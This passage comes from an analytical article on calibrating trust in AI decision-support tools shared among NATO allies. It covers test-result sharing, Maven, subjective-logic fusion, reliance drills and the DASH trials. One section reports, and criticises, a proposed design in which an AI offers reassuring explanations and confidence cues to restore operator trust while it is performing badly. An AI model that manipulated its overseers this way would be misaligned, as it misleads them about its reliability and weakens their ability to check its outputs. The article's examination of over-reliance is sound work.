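| Training data | To know which vehicles, terrain and weather the tool has learned from | The images reveal what the ally's sensors can see and where they have been looking |
| Test results | To compare the tool's accuracy with her own | Good results reveal a capability, and poor ones embarrass the supplier |
| Known failures | To know which outputs to check | An enemy could exploit them |
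| Confidence threshold | To know what "probable" means on this system | It may reflect secret rules of engagement |
| Version and hardware | To know whether old test results still apply | The details could help someone attack the software |
| Data behind an output | To check the output herself | The source may be secret, or the network too slow |

The most useful information about an AI tool is often the most sensitive. Analysts can use a list of the tool's known failures to decide which labels to check, but an enemy could use the same list to paint its trucks so that the tool mislabels them.

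Lin-Greenberg (2020) warned in the *Texas National Security Review* that countries would have to overcome political barriers to sharing the sensitive data that AI systems need. The Atlantic Council's *Fusion on paper or in practice?* still describes NATO's data as fragmented across national systems and shared selectively.

Older technology adds to the problem. Link 16, a NATO standard for sharing battlefield data, dates from the 1990s and carries processed tracks instead of raw sensor data, as ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* explains. Each radar system turns its echoes into tracks and discards those it cannot confidently identify. A crew that receives an ally's track therefore cannot examine the original echoes, or any discarded ones that might have cast doubt on the track.

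In CSET's *Coalition Operations* (September 2026), Emelia Probasco, Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn examined how AI decision support could help allies build a shared picture of the battlefield, choose targets, translate, and decide what information to release to foreign partners. They found advantages in all four tasks, but concluded that the main obstacles are political or bureaucratic. Allies have incompatible networks and conflicting classification rules, and staff track national caveats (the limits each country sets on its participation) in "enormous spreadsheets".

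AI software that speeds up the release of information could also help allies share test results. But an officer can trust it too much or too little, and so release a document that should be withheld or withhold one that should be released. A mistaken refusal is harder to notice, because an ally who never receives a document may not know it exists and so won't complain.

An ally can provide some useful evidence of its tool's accuracy without revealing how the tool works. It can share a short card with results for each condition, such as "right on 41 of 50 vehicles in forest by day", along with the software version and the date. It can also take a blind test, in which the receiving country supplies images whose correct labels it knows, and the ally runs its tool on them and returns only the tool's labels. The model and its training data stay secret, though the receiving country has to reveal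 some of its own images.

### One tool for 32 countries

NATO's version of Maven avoids part of this problem by giving allies the same tool. It became fully operational in June 2026 and has more than 10,000 users, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* reports that all 32 members have access, although the rollout so far covers only Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations.

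CSET says that NATO gave Maven initial security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, while accreditation on US networks can take 18 months. But security accreditation concerns whether software can safely handle secret data, so it isn't evidence of how often the software's recommendations are right.

Maven can also enforce some national caveats automatically. If a country supplies an image marked "not for targeting", a tag in the file prevents staff from using it in the targeting process by mistake. NATO could attach reliability information in the same way, so that a label from a classifier tested only in the desert always comes with a note of that limit. But tags that restrict images can also hide evidence the targeting officer needs. If a hidden image shows that a supposed launcher is a crane, the officer will be more confident than the evidence justifies. The screen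 could at least show that relevant material exists, unless its existence is also secret.

A shared AI tool may behave differently in different places. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions* describes an experiment in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times with the model's deliberate randomness turned off. The runs produced 80 different texts because the software performed its calculations differently depending on how it grouped requests. When the researchers removed this effect, all 1,000 texts matched. The experiment was not military, and the differing texts were not necessarily mistakes, but the result is a good reason to repeat important tests on each country's own computers.

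Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven task force, says the generals and admirals support Maven but a "frozen middle" of his peers would rather stick with PowerPoint. Their reluctance could be under-trust, but it could also be that they lack training or that their present methods work well for their jobs. Without results for the same officers working with and without Maven, nobody can say whether persuading them to use it would improve their decisions.

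### Trust in a new team

Staff in a newly formed coalition have to start work before they know how good each other's tools are. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea of swift trust to this situation. The term comes from research on temporary human teams, whose members have no shared history and provisionally trust one another based on role, professionalism and apparent competence. Swift trust lets a team begin at once, but errors or unclear behaviour can quickly destroy that trust.

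Operators might similarly judge an AI tool by an ally's reputation, a polished display or the kind of assurance about testing that swayed the West Point cadets. They cannot tell from any of these how well the tool identifies trucks in a forest.

Fernando and colleagues propose software that would use sensors to measure an operator's workload, stress and emotion, infer the operator's trust from them, and adapt its explanations to that trust. They present a design but no trial data. One of the software's rules could make calibration worse, because when the AI performs badly, the software may offer reassuring explanations to recover the operator's trust and use confidence indicators to reinforce the impression that the AI is competent.

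It would be safer for an analyst to trust the tool provisionally. She could check its first 20 labels herself and rely on it only if at least 17 are right. A tool that is right 90% of the time would have about an 87% chance of passing this test, and one that is right 60% of the time would have about a 2% chance. The test works only where she can identify the vehicles reliably without the tool, and she should repeat it when conditions change.

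### Combining partners' evidence

An analyst who has outputs from her own country's tool and a partner's may need to know how much the partner's should change her mind. Subjective logic, which also underlies evidential deep learning, is one way to calculate this. It expresses an opinion about a statement as three numbers that add up to 1: belief (b), disbelief (d) and uncertainty (u).

Suppose the statement is "this vehicle is a missile launcher". Her own tool gives a belief of 0.6, a disbelief of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.3. The partner's tool gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but she has seen little evidence of its quality and gives it a trust value, t, of 0.5. She first discounts the partner's opinion:

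- Belief = t × b = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- Disbelief = t × d = 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05
- Uncertainty = 1 − t + t × u = 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55

*Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* similarly discounts an opinion by a single probability, in a method for checking sensor tracking. *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) gives a more general version in which the trust value is itself an opinion, with its own belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In that version, distrust of the partner and ignorance about it both turn into uncertainty about the vehicle, so the analyst should record separately which applies. More test results would help if she knows little about the tool, but not if she already knows that it is bad.

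She then combines her own tool's opinion (1) with the discounted one (2) by cumulative fusion, using the formula in *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025):

- D = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂ = 0.3 + 0.55 − 0.165 = 0.685
- Belief = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / D = (0.33 + 0.12) / 0.685 ≈ 0.66
- Disbelief = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / D = (0.055 + 0.015) / 0.685 ≈ 0.10
- Uncertainty = u₁u₂ / D = 0.165 / 0.685 ≈ 0.24

To turn an opinion into a probability, she divides the uncertainty according to the base rate, a, which is how common launchers are before anyone looks at the image. van der Heijden, Kopp and Kargl (2018), in *Multi-Source Fusion Operations in Subjective Logic*, give the formula:

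probability = b + a × u

If half the vehicles of this size are launchers, her own tool's opinion gives a probability of 75% and the combined opinion gives 78%. If only one in 20 is a launcher, the combined probability falls to 67%. The partner's apparently confident output made little difference, largely because of the discount.

Halving the trust value in this way removes about nine-tenths of the evidence behind the partner's opinion. Van der Heijden and colleagues explain that each opinion corresponds to an amount of evidence. With their usual settings, the partner's original opinion is equivalent to 16 observations for the statement and 2 against, while the discounted opinion is equivalent to about 1.5 for and 0.2 against. An analyst who only wants each of the partner's observations to count half as much should halve the 16 and the 2 instead. The combined opinion would then have a belief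 of 0.77 and an uncertainty of 0.13.

The result is also only as reliable as its inputs. Where they can, staff should base opinions on checked cases rather than on an evidential network's raw scores. The trust value needs evidence too. If the ally withholds its test results, 0.5 may be a guess, and a commander who sees only the precise figure "78%" might not realize that.

### Shared data and shared suppliers

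Cumulative fusion adds up the evidence from each source, which makes sense only if the sources are independent. Suppose the partner's tool is the same software as the analyst's, run on the same image, and gives the same opinion of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. Fusing the two without a discount reduces the uncertainty from 0.30 to 0.18, even though the second opinion adds no new evidence about the vehicle. With five countries running the same software on that image, the uncertainty drops to 0.08.

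Different tools can have the same weaknesses. Palantir supplies Maven to both NATO and the United States. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* reports that in August 2026 Britain gained access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs to train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. The data should improve British tools, but a British classifier and a Ukrainian one trained on the same images might both fail on a vehicle missing from those images. Separate development does not guarantee different weaknesses, since studies of software reliability have found that independently written programs can fail on the same inputs.

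Averaging fusion is more cautious. According to van der Heijden and colleagues, it averages the sources' evidence instead of adding it. If two copies of the same tool give the same opinion, averaging correctly returns that opinion. In the original example, averaging gives a belief of 0.53, a disbelief of 0.08 and an uncertainty of 0.39. The uncertainty is higher than her own tool's because the partner's discounted opinion dilutes the evidence. If she knows that the partner's tool adds nothing, she should ignore it.

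Most pairs of tools will be partly independent, and neither method fits that case exactly. Staff can measure how often the tools make the same errors by running both on the same labelled images. Suppose each tool chooses between two labels and is right 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of images, and a label they agree on will be right about 99% of the time. If both are wrong on 7% of images, a label they agree on will be right only about 93% of the time, and a program that treats agreement as near-certainty will encourage over-trust.

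Lynch wants NATO's national and commercial partners to share one common AI model and interface. Test results would then be much easier to share, because every ally would be testing the same model. But agreement between allies would be almost worthless as a check on that model, because they would all be relying on it. Political resistance to American suppliers is pushing some countries towards their own "sovereign AI", which CSET warns may complicate joint operations. Separate tools would be harder to learn, but they might make different mistakes, so agreement between them could be a more useful check.

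### Changing reliability on purpose

A coalition can learn how its operators respond to a failing tool by making one fail in an exercise. Suppose 60 analysts from three countries sort drone images with an ally's classifier:

1. Each analyst first labels some images alone, which gives his unaided accuracy.
2. The organisers randomly choose half the analysts from each country to receive prompts from the detector. The rest use the same tool and displays without prompts.
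3. The classifier is right 90% of the time at first. Without announcing it, the organisers switch to images on which it is right 60% of the time, and later switch back.
4. The analysts learn correct answers only as late, and as rarely, as they would in an operation.

The organisers should choose at random, within each country, which analysts receive prompts. If all the Canadians received prompts and none of the Britons did, a difference in training could look like an effect of the prompts. The organisers should also use images that the classifier gets wrong, such as those of repainted trucks, instead of replacing labels at random, because real failures often follow a pattern that an attentive analyst can learn.

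Without the unprompted group, the organisers could not tell whether prompts helped or whether people noticed the errors on their own. A third group could receive the same number of prompts at random times. If that group did as well as the group prompted by the detector, the prompts would be useful but the detector would be unnecessary.

A separate test with many short cases is likely to be more informative than a large exercise, because an exercise designed to rehearse a whole headquarters may give each operator only a few comparable decisions. Large exercises do offer many potential participants. NATO's STEADFAST DUEL 2026 involved about 8,000 people from all 32 members, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, and 1% of them would be 80 people, more than took part in Okamura's experiment with changing weather.

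### Planted errors

Organisers can also plant individual mistakes. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a reliance drill, in which an organisation deliberately makes an AI's advice worse to find out whether people notice. They compare it to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. Airports similarly use threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons. Real bombs are so rare that a screener might otherwise never practise spotting one.

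A drill has five stages:

1. Decide what mistake to plant.
2. Assess the risk.
3. Run the drill.
4. Look for any harm it caused and correct it.
5. Help people who relied on the mistake, starting with a simple warning and moving to a course if necessary.

Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem one would solve better without it, so the planted mistake must be one the analyst would have avoided alone. Organisers can check this by showing the images to similar analysts who do not have the tool. If most of them also mistake the launcher for a truck, accepting the planted label does not indicate over-reliance.

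Drills of this kind detect only over-reliance, so an analyst who rejected every label would pass. Organisers should also include correct labels that look wrong at first, such as one for a launcher under a tarpaulin, and record how often analysts reject them.

Planting errors makes a tool less accurate while people are learning how far to trust it. If a classifier is right 95% of the time and organisers corrupt one label in 20, its accuracy drops to about 90%, so analysts see roughly twice as many mistakes and may sensibly become more suspicious. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that drills could cause over-correction, make staff anxious or drive them to unmonitored AI tools, and recommend a debriefing after each one. They propose the method but did not test whether it reduces over-reliance.

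They also say nobody should run a drill on live nuclear command systems, and they advise particular caution where decisions are rushed or irreversible. The same reasoning rules out planting false labels in live targeting or air defence. Even in image analysis, an ally might copy a planted label into its own picture of the battlefield before the organisers withdraw it. All partners need to agree in advance on who can plant errors, who can stop the drill and who sees each officer's results.

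### Deciding whether the system passes

Organisers should set the pass criteria before the exercise so that the results do not influence the choice of criteria. The limits below are examples for analysts sorting drone images.

| Criterion | Measure | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Share of wrong outputs accepted | At least a third lower than in the unprompted group |
| Under-reliance | Share of right outputs rejected | At most two percentage points higher than in the unprompted group |
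| Time to adjust | Images from the change in reliability until eight of the last ten choices suit the new conditions | Median at most half the unprompted group's |
| False cues per hour | Prompts given to operators whose reliance was appropriate | No more than two |

The system should meet all four. If a program frightened everyone into ignoring the classifier, it would do very well on over-reliance, and people would adjust quickly when the classifier failed. But they would rely on it too little and be slow to return to it once it recovered. The organisers should therefore measure how long people take to adjust after both the failure and the recovery. They should also count people who never adjusted as slower than everyone else, because leaving them out would make the result look better than it was.

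False cues need an hourly limit because an error rate that is tolerable in a slow-paced job can be intolerable in a faster one. The detector in the earlier example gives 95 unwarranted cues per 1,000 decisions. At that rate, it would needlessly interrupt an analyst who sorts 250 images an hour about 24 times an hour, but a planner who makes six decisions an hour only about once every two hours.

An air defence crew might accept some false cues during quiet periods but hardly any during an engagement. A small exercise may not show whether a system meets a strict limit, so organisers should report the plausible range for each result as well as the average.

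### Keeping the source of each claim

On 9 November 1979, someone mistakenly transmitted a recorded missile attack scenario beyond the headquarters of the North American air defence command, and American fighter aircraft took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, and the aircraft returned.

Eurasia Review's analyst uses this case to warn about AI in exercises. In an imagined example, one AI assistant summarises a fictional missile strike, another turns the summary into a briefing, and a third uses the briefing to recommend a response. The label "exercise" is lost in the process, and an officer receives three consistent documents that all come from one invented event. Real intelligence can lose information about its origin in a similar way, as when the standard format of the false report about the Chinese ship hid the chatbot's role.

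A useful log would therefore record each claim's original sensor or document, every tool and person that changed it, the software version, and whether the claim came from an exercise. The exercise label should be part of the data, so that it stays attached when someone copies the text into a briefing. The same article recommends testing this by introducing faults. Organisers could strip the label from one fictional report and check whether the system stops the report before it reaches an operational screen.

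Staff can also use such a log to correct a combined opinion. *Cumulative and Averaging Fission of Beliefs* (2007) describes how to reverse fusion. If staff discover that the partner's tool was faulty, they can remove its opinion (0.4, 0.05, 0.55) from the combined opinion and recover their own tool's (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), but only if the partner's opinion was logged separately.

An ally may refuse to name a secret source in a shared log, but it could give each source a fixed code. Staff could then see that three reports all depend on "source 17" without learning what that source is.

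### What published trials measured

The best-known coalition trial of AI decision support tools is DASH 3, an experiment the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas with Canada and the United Kingdom. It was part of a 2025 series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Seven teams supplied tools that generated courses of action, such as ways for a bomber to reach a target with the refuelling and air defence suppression it would need.

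The official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service, mainly reports how quickly plans were produced and how good they were. The AI produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of those from the best systems were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. The gap is large, but it compares the best AI systems with ordinary human performance.

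The account's only evidence on trust is remarks by participants. One US lieutenant who began as a sceptic came to trust the AI more and described some of its outputs as "about 80% solutions". Her trust may well have been justified, but the account has no data on how often operators accepted bad plans or rejected good ones, so it cannot show whether their trust was calibrated. The best systems would have produced few bad plans. An operator who reviewed 20 plans from a tool that is right 97% of the time would have a better than even chance of seeing no bad plans.

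DASH 3 also left out some of the conditions that make coalition work difficult. The organisers kept the level of classification low so that allies could take part, which avoided the problem of secret test results. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people announced events such as airfield closures. The account reports no AI hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs), which is a good result for the tools but provides no evidence on whether operators would have spotted one.

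In another DASH experiment in 2025, two companies' systems generated more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). At one minute per solution, a person would need more than 100 hours to check them all. The systems also ranked their solutions, so in practice an operator would rely on the ranking. A test of reliance should therefore include errors planted in the ranking.

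ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected data on operators' workload in a later event. Competing companies' tools ran in a single test environment through government-owned software. Organisers could probably use that software to change a tool's reliability or plant errors without each company's help, which would make DASH a convenient place to run the missing tests.

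In October 2025, British and American researchers ran trials at two military bases in England, described in *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* by Dstl, the UK's defence laboratory. The trials used methods from In the Moment, a DARPA programme on whether people delegate more readily to an AI that shares their priorities. The researchers first measured each participant's priorities, such as whether to treat an injured attacker or a victim first. Participants then entered a mass-casualty scene in virtual reality, reviewed decisions by a "medic" and said whether they would delegate to that medic. The medic was an AI that either matched their priorities or did not, and they learned this only afterwards.

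Hiding the AI separated the effect of shared priorities from people's attitudes to machines, but it also means the trial cannot show whether medics trust an AI too much because it is an AI. The scenarios had no correct answer, so over-reliance in the usual sense did not apply. Dstl's announcement describes the design but gives no results.

Even if people delegate more to an AI that shares their values, that would not make their trust well calibrated, because an AI could share a medic's priorities and still misjudge how badly someone is bleeding. One of the priorities in the trial was whether to favour patients from a similar military background. In a coalition hospital, an AI that matched a British medic's preference for British soldiers might gain the medic's trust and leave an equally injured Canadian waiting.

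### What official rules require

The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020. A May 2021 memo set out six tenets for applying them, including testing, real-time monitoring of the technology and cooperation with allies. A project could monitor the technology closely without measuring whether operators accept its mistakes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's progress in its October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*.

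The tenets are also weaker than binding rules. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," said Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the 378 AI uses the Pentagon reported. The answers suggest a problem, but they can't show how common it is across the department.

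A 2022 plan set out 64 efforts to apply the tenets, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts. A council meant to solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staffing problem and give the council a formal charter.

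The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy put speed first. Kane and Chaudhry report that the strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law, and told the department to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. A month leaves little time to test a model with trained operators, let alone with allies. Operators who had learned the old model's weaknesses would also have to learn the new one's.

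One of the five principles in Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires the relevant people to adequately understand AI systems and their outputs. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, turned the principles into internal requirements. A War on the Rocks article still called in autumn 2026 for stronger safeguards, including mandatory testing and openness about how the forces use AI. Britain had just announced an AI partnership with the United States to help their forces work together, so weak testing in one country could affect operators in the other.

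NATO's AI principles, adopted in 2021, include lawfulness, reliability, traceability and governability. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Each member still applies its own procedures, and the principles do not define how much over-reliance is acceptable. NATO could settle such details through a standardisation agreement. It already has hundreds of these on matters such as air defence and data formats, and Lynch wants the same rigour for AI. A useful first agreement would specify which conditions the card accompanying a shared tool must list, how many checked cases it must report, and when the results expire.
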